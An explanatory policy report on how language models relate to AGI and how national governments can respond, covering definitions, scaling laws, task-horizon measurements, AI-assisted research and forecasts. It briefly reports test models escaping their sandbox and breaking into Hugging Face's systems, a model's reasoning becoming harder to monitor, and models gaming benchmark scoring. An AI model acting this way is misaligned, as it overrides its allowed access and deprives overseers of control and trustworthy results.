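# From large language models to artificial general intelligence: how national governments can respond

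## Language models, AGI and the interest of governments

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, with further training, learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term that usually means an AI system that performs most cognitive work at or above human level. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only one kind of task. Superintelligence means AI far above the best humans in most fields.

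Governments have begun to plan for AGI because language models have become so general and because the companies that build them openly aim to reach it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks his company already has. "I think we're there," he told reporters in September 2026 about a new model called GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Whether he is right depends mostly on what he means by AGI.

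### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a huge body of text: web pages, books, computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that really followed. For a text of T tokens, training reduces this quantity:

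L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token xₜ, given the tokens before it. Each token adds almost nothing to L if p is near 1, and much more as p falls towards 0. The program lowers L by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry without anyone entering them, because they help it predict tokens. For example, a network that can do some of the physics in a worked problem can more easily predict the last line. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

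A network that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers. Then they ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict those choices, and its score is used as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A known weakness of this method is that raters can prefer answers that aren't true. In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need raters, because a program can check the result or run the code. Extensive training on problems that can be checked this way produced "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

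An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers run the model inside a program called a harness. When the model produces a command, such as to search the web, run code or click a button, the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Long tasks are difficult because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Earlier models in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, worked within this limit by summarizing their own work, but each summary could leave out why a fix had failed. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

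The harness, meaning the software around a model, can affect test results as much as the model itself. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a plain harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Officials who test a model are therefore testing it together with a harness, and a plain harness may lead them to greatly underestimate what the model can do.

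### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matches people, or that needs constant direction, would not qualify. The words "most" and "work" are a problem because, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, the wording leaves open which tasks qualify. If physical jobs such as nursing and roofing count, software without a body is much further from meeting the definition. The RAND researchers' own working definition is a little easier to meet because it requires a system to perform most economically valuable work only "at or above" human level.

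Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, preferred a scale to a finish line. Their "Levels of AGI" rate a system on how well it performs and on how general it is:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

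A system can rank high in a single field. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is rated Virtuoso but narrow. Among general systems, the chatbots of around 2024 reached only Emerging, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recount in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, they also object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead.

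*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To measure this, it adapts human test batteries based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The tests cover ten abilities worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 points counts as AGI.

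| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score doubled in two years, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero because neither model could stably store what it had just learned. The exact totals deserve less trust than the pattern of scores across abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, distinguishes the psychological theory, which predates the AI debate, from the tests, weights and pass mark, which the AI researchers chose themselves. Leaving out memory storage, for instance,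 would raise GPT-5's score to 63% (57 points out of 90). Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

Surveys of AI researchers use two more constructs, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker, which is a much lower standard. In the same 2023 survey, the median date for full automation was 69 years later than the median date for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time an economy takes to adopt machines, but they also list it as a framing effect, in which the form of the question changes the answer. Because the choice of question may change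 the date this much, planners should check which question a forecast answers before they consider its date.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Brockman answered yes using a loose definition of AGI, systems that are generally smarter than humans, and left users to judge. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra did remarkably well by that standard, needing fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the game levels in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation still declines to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

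The case is weaker under OpenAI's own charter, which defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most paid work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, which is more than double the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but far from 100%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% ...* (2026) observes that OpenAI did not report a result on GDPval, its test that compares models with human professionals. The AutomationBench score does not settle the question, because it does not show how a person would have done, but it is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition.

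A model's rating on DeepMind's scale depends on which tasks are counted. Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and it helped to prove a new result about the gaps between prime numbers, which puts it far above the median skilled adult in that field. A general rating requires comparable strength in nearly every other field. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, before Astra, lists tasks at which the models of that time were worse than almost all humans: projects longer than a couple of days, simple web navigation, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from experience beyond the context window. Astra has closed much of the gap in using a computer, but OpenAI's launch tables have no score for running a project over several weeks. One could argue for a general rating of Competent, but Expert looks out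 of reach on this evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra has no official score on their scale. It would surely beat GPT-5's 57. Whether it could reach 100 depends in part on whether searchable notes in a file count as long-term memory, which could affect its score by up to ten points. Astra is clearly not close to fully automating labor.

Scholars with no commercial stake also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argued that it does, months before Astra appeared. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. If a law took effect "when AGI arrives", a judge would have to settle this disagreement.

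### Capability, deployment, transformation

For a government, it may be more useful to ask what stage a given ability has reached. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first is capability, when some system has the ability, probably inside the company that built it, and outsiders may find that hard to verify. The second is deployment, when the ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. The third is transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable on a large scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

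The gaps between the stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the gaps will be as long for AI, because software spreads immediately through the cloud and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

Each stage suits a different kind of policy. Safety and security measures have to start at the capability stage, because a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rules that applied only to products on the market would not have covered those models. Conditions on access can work at the deployment stage. OpenAI, for example, blocked Astra's most advanced hacking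 abilities in the versions it released. Policies on labor and education can wait for evidence of transformation, because officials can watch wages and hiring and adjust. Officials who retrain a workforce because of a benchmark result may well prepare people for the wrong jobs.

How officials define AGI also affects what they recommend. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' advice varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

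### Why governments care, and what only a state can do

Security is the most immediate concern. Astra is the first OpenAI model that the company has rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Such capabilities don't require AGI under any definition. A second concern is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. The Hugging Face breach was a small instance of this, and OpenAI concedes that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

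The other reasons concern money and power. Todd argues that an AI able to do almost everything a person can would be less like a tool and more like an addition to the labor force, which could speed up economic growth. Growth stayed at about 2% a year even after electricity and computers were introduced. Such an AI could also reduce wages and the taxes that depend on them, and give its owners an extraordinary advantage. In its charter, OpenAI pledges not to enable uses that "unduly concentrate power", and citizens might reasonably want the same pledge from their government.

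Companies can deal with some of this alone. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests, but no company can delay a competitor's model. OpenAI has also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, but that promise binds nobody else. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects that it will sometimes have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further. International bodies have a wider reach but weaker powers. Most have no police, cannot tax, and can do little without their members' agreement. The European Union, which can fine companies directly, is the main exception.

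A national authority has several powers that neither can match:

- Law. A legislature can bind every developer in the country at once, including those that would never volunteer.
- Courts. Judges can order a company to hand over documents, stop an activity or pay for damage.
- Budgets. A government can pay for testing laboratories and computing power, and as a large customer it can set conditions on what it buys.
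- Intelligence services. They can look into foreign projects, warn companies about spies, and judge from secret knowledge whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous.
- Borders. Officials can control exports of advanced chips, screen foreign investment and decide which researchers may enter.

These powers apply only within a state's borders, and a file of model weights can be sent abroad in minutes. Most countries also have no frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable models of its time, so they can regulate how people use such models but have little say over how they are trained. A state may also choose not to use the power it has. When OpenAI released Astra, the American review of new models before release was voluntary, and the European Commission could evaluate a model only once it was on the market, as Constantin reported.

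### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The exact release dates of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
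- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- November 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, its newest models as of early December.

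## The evidence that language models lead to AGI, and the case against

The argument that language models lead to AGI starts with the forecast that larger networks trained on more text get better at predicting text, and this forecast has held up well. The argument also depends on the disputed claim that better prediction, combined with further training, will keep producing wider abilities until a system can do most of the thinking that people do for a living.

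### The argument from scaling

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss L, the quantity that pretraining reduces, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in 2022, after training more than 400 models of different sizes. Their formula is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, meaning the weights that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss is the sum of three terms:

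- E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69.
- A/N^α is the cost of a network's limited size. The team's α was 0.34, so ten times as many parameters shrink this term by a factor of 2.2.
- B/D^β is the cost of limited training text. With the team's β of 0.28, ten times as much text shrinks it by a factor of 1.9.

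Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test the idea, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With the team's values for A (406) and B (411), its loss comes to about 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the text by ten lowers the loss to about 1.81, but takes a hundred times as much compute, since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The drop in loss is equivalent to reducing the uncertainty at each step from seven equally likely tokens to six.

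That improvement looks small for a hundredfold increase in cost, but its value depends on what the model had to learn to achieve it, which the formula doesn't measure. The formula predicts how well a model will predict text. It can't be used to work out the loss at which a model will be able to draft a contract or find a bug.

Small, smooth gains in prediction can also look like sudden new skills. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per token, it succeeds 60% of the time. Sarma and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which apparently sudden "emergent abilities" looked gradual once researchers scored probabilities instead of marking whole answers right or wrong. This makes the jumps easier to explain, but it does little to help officials predict which ability will appear next.

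Researchers have since corrected some of the formula's constants, and the leading developers no longer publish such fits for their best models. The general pattern has held up better, over several orders of magnitude of compute. Developers have increased the compute used to train frontier models four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so a hundredfold increase takes about three years. More text is harder to obtain. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. After that, the third term stops shrinking unless model-written text can replace human-written text.

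The formula does not cover reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, the method that produced the reasoning models. So the scaling laws are good evidence that pretraining was still improving models, but rather weak evidence about AGI. Assessing progress toward AGI requires measuring what the models can do.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's "50% time horizon" as the time human experts take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would.

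METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model attempts each task six times. Staff then search the runs for cases in which the model gamed the scoring, and fit a logistic curve to what remains. One way to write the curve is:

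P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, k sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half.

METR (2026) confirmed with a larger set of tasks that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, a growth rate of about 3.6-fold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster recent pace, with a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she guessed in January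 that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

The twelve-hour estimate is too imprecise for anyone, including Cotra, to take literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few hard tasks. In January METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31, out of 228. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used far longer and more open-ended tasks. They warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

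*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned the assumption that each tenfold increase in task length is equally hard. For the 26 models studied, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the early growth easier to achieve, but today's models are well past that range.

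The trend is thus better evidence than any single figure on it. But METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They have clear instructions and a score that a program can compute, and the people who set the human times were new to them. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours and that an employee who knows the project might do much faster. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

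### AI that does AI research, and new mathematics

AI research is the work where success by models would matter most, because if models can do it, they can help build better models, which can then do more of the research. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model with which Brockman thought AGI had arrived. The post claims only that OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up only a very small share of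 what the agents wrote. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it is hard to see how it has already built AGI as its own charter defines it.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a researcher's task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the percentages in the first two rows below. The other two rows are rough calculations based on fitting METR's curve to each month's two percentages.

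| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unaided, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Finished unaided, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the length of real research tasks that agents finish half the time doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The length they finish 80% of the time hardly changed. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so the last row is especially uncertain.

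Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. In the September study, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the task lengths were estimates. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they hand over harder ones as they come to trust them, the figures understate the improvement.

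METR tried to measure whether all this speeds up progress at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the speedup. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, probably could not fully automate AI research.

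The results in mathematics are harder to dispute. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The same day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts as one of the two big open problems in optimization. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted the disproof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, also came out in November. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited GPT-6.2 Astra with all of the main ideas in their faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of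 links that connects every point in a network with the least total length.

No training text contained these proofs, so the models cannot have been reproducing them from memory. But mathematics is about the most favorable field for this kind of system, because a model can try a thousand approaches and a checker can reject those that fail.

### The case against, tested on the results of 2026

The best-known technical objection comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist. As Sarma and colleagues summarize his argument, a system that produces one token at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because it lacks a model of how the world works, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. LeCun would instead train networks to predict abstract representations of what they observe, such as where a falling cup will end up, without generating every detail.

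This objection is much weaker than it was. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules, and GPT-6 Astra usually did so more efficiently than the median person. That is difficult without something that deserves to be called a world model, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. LeCun could reply that he was criticizing pure text predictors, and that an agent with reinforcement learning, tools and a memory is a different kind of system. That may be right, but developers built such agents by adding to language models instead of replacing them, which is close to what his opponents predicted. His point about the senses still holds, since neither writing proofs nor playing turn-based games requires a machine to perceive and act in a physical place such as a kitchen.

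A related criticism is that language models only recombine what they have read. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which models cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent the architecture that comes after them. The proofs of 2026 refute the general criticism, unless "recombining" is defined so broadly that it includes what mathematicians do. The stronger version is still open. Testing a new neural network design takes a long and expensive experiment, and no program can certify the design in advance.

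The objection that language models lack continual learning has held up better. A person who joins a project is slow for a month and then gets faster, because she remembers who to ask and what broke last time. A language model's weights don't change while it works, so it starts each job like the newcomer in METR's comparison, with only the notes its harness has kept. The notes help, but they don't yet replace experience. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

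Another concern is reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that METR's chart uses a 50% success rate, and that few employers would keep someone who succeeded only half the time. METR answers that the trend at 80% success looks much like the trend at 50%, and that measuring a horizon at 99% would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

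Reliability matters more when failures are hard to detect. If failures are obvious, a system that succeeds half the time is very useful, because in five independent tries it will succeed at least once 97% of the time. But undetected errors accumulate, so a project of ten stages, each 90% reliable, comes out right only 35% of the time. This largely explains why the same models can settle old conjectures and still be unsatisfactory for office work.

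*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to estimate that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work with the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes in the table above. The exact multiples are doubtful because Naam had to infer many of the METR-style horizons from other benchmarks. Some of the researchers' requests may also have been impossible. If 15% were, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and better models would seem to make little progress. But correcting for this would have to make a very large difference to close a thirtyfold gap. Poor reliability on messy work is probably the strongest remaining objection.

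Judgment is another obstacle for language models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer, and much of the work in a research laboratory or a ministry can't be scored that way. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised. Two tasks are a small sample, and models have overtaken people on many tests that once seemed beyond them. But these tasks were chosen for their relevance to AI research, where the optimists' case most depends on progress.

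Language models do expert work on hard problems but fail at things most people find simple. Google DeepMind's Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this "jaggedness" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Performance is uneven even among technical fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

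Critics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The result shows that doubt was mainstream among researchers. It is weaker evidence now, because the answers predate everything described above from 2026 and the question was about scaling up. Developers have scaled up their models, but they have also changed the training and added tools and memory, so a respondent could have been right about scaling and still have underestimated progress.

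The last objection concerns the people who claim that AGI is coming. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype", a promise to transform civilization at some unspecified date. Nobody can check such a promise, whereas ordinary hype is about a product due soon and leads to disappointment if the product is bad. Meanwhile, deep hype attracts venture capital and makes regulation look obsolete. These incentives are real. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies spending the most on AI also make some of the boldest forecasts, so their spending is not independent confirmation.

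Companies with a stake in these claims can still be right, and the claims have become easier to check. OpenAI named a target month for its research intern and has named another for its automated researcher, although it also wrote the definition and did the measuring itself, which is not ideal. Not all the companies' leaders treat rules as obsolete, either. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The hype critique gives a government good reason to discount what companies announce and to ask for their data, but it is not a reason to doubt a proof that Lean accepts.

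### Why informed people still disagree

People who accept all these results can still expect very different futures. Sarma and colleagues trace the differences to three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

The first question is whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Optimists expect them to be, with more compute and modest improvements. Others think something basic is missing, but disagree about whether supplying it requires a clever addition to current methods or a new approach. Better benchmark scores won't settle this, because both camps predict them. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether the next generation of models, with training runs that cost $10 billion or more, can handle truly unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning. Given this year's results, one could ask more specifically whether skill gained on problems with checkable answers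 carries over to problems without them. The ARC-AGI-3 results and the proofs support the optimists on unfamiliar problems, but the results on METR's judgment tasks and Epoch's office work support the doubters on the other points.

A second disagreement is about how quickly the use of AI will spread. Those who expect slow adoption point to regulation, liability, the need to reorganize firms, and workers who object. They can also cite an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools in both studies are now badly out of date, but the METR result is still a reason to be wary of people's impressions of their own productivity,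 including those of AI researchers who report that agents have sped them up.

Some people expect AI to spread faster than electricity and computers did, because a capable enough system can learn on the job and handle its own installation. This argument depends on continual learning, so someone who doubts that models will acquire that ability also has a reason to expect slow adoption.

The third question is how fast capability will grow once AI does much of the research. Some arithmetic from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, helps here. Suppose agents take over a share f of research work and do it s times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by:

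1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, research goes 3.6 times faster. If they do that 80% instantly, research still goes only five times faster, because people must do the remaining fifth at their old speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, along with compute for experiments, to become the bottleneck in its own laboratories.

People who foresee a rapid takeoff, in which years of progress fit into months or weeks, in effect expect f to climb close to 100%. At 99%, the limit on the speedup is a hundredfold. Those who expect a persistent bottleneck think that the last part of the work, perhaps choosing what to work on or waiting for an experiment to finish, will not be automated for a decade or more. Others take a position in between and expect very fast but continuous growth, with each advance visible before the next one arrives. METR's estimate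 of a doubled pace at Anthropic is consistent with the early stage of either a rapid takeoff or continuous growth. It fits the bottleneck view less well, but does not exclude it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if new ideas are getting harder to find, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate.

AI progress would be hardest for a government to notice if models improved quickly inside the laboratories but spread slowly outside them, because wages, hiring and productivity would all look normal. The companies own the evidence that could reveal this progress, such as records of which research tasks agents complete and how much faster the work goes, and Anthropic has already shown that it will withhold some of it.

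## Planning for AGI without knowing when it will come

Governments can't wait for researchers to agree on when AGI will arrive, because a testing laboratory takes years to staff and a reform of unemployment insurance takes years to pass and put into effect. Officials who plan that far ahead tend to ask for a date, but forecasts range from the near future to the next century.

### Where the dates come from

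Sarma and colleagues collected the main forecasts. The table shows how the central estimates have moved.

| Forecast | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labor | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |
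| Ajeya Cotra's compute model | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (others' update, 2025) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* | about 2027 (early 2025) | about 2030 (late 2025) |

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 but did not publish their journal article until October 2025, so their often-quoted date of 2047 is the view of people who had only recently seen GPT-4. Knowing the technology does not make researchers good at predicting dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 older predictions and could not tell the experts' from anyone else's. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast.

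The two survey rows are far apart because respondents were answering different questions, but even with the same definition, a change of wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Researchers can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or they can name a year and ask for the chance. The answers would match if respondents already had a probability in mind for every year, but most people estimate on the spot, and a named year such as 2040 probably shifts their estimate. A question about jobs may also make respondents think of a nurse or a judge, whom it is hard to imagine replacing, while "every task" stays abstract.

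The Forecasting Research Institute published newer forecasts from a panel of experts in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be as important as a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came out a year later. One result can't establish who forecasts better, but it fits a pattern. In an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

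Metaculus combines its users' predictions and scores them for accuracy. Its forecasts have a good record on short-term questions with clear answers. Whether AGI has arrived is not such a question, so the site has to define AGI by a list of checkable criteria. These are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, so the date it forecasts is probably too early. Markets that use real money have another problem. Few people want to tie up their money for ten years, and when a market has so few traders, a rich one can move the price.

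Cotra's model starts from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. She used it to estimate how much compute it would take to train a comparable system, then projected chip prices, budgets and better algorithms forward to the year when somebody could afford it. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of a thousand or more. A thousandfold error moves the date by about four years if the compute available for training grows fivefold a year, as it has lately, but by about twenty years if it doubles every two years.

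Company leaders give the earliest dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he expected models to match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Company leaders see models before anyone else, but their predictions also help them raise money.

Sarma and colleagues trust the forecasts' shared shift toward earlier dates much more than any particular date. That seems right, but they probably overstate how independent the forecasting methods are. Forecasters read each other's work and react to the same model releases, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

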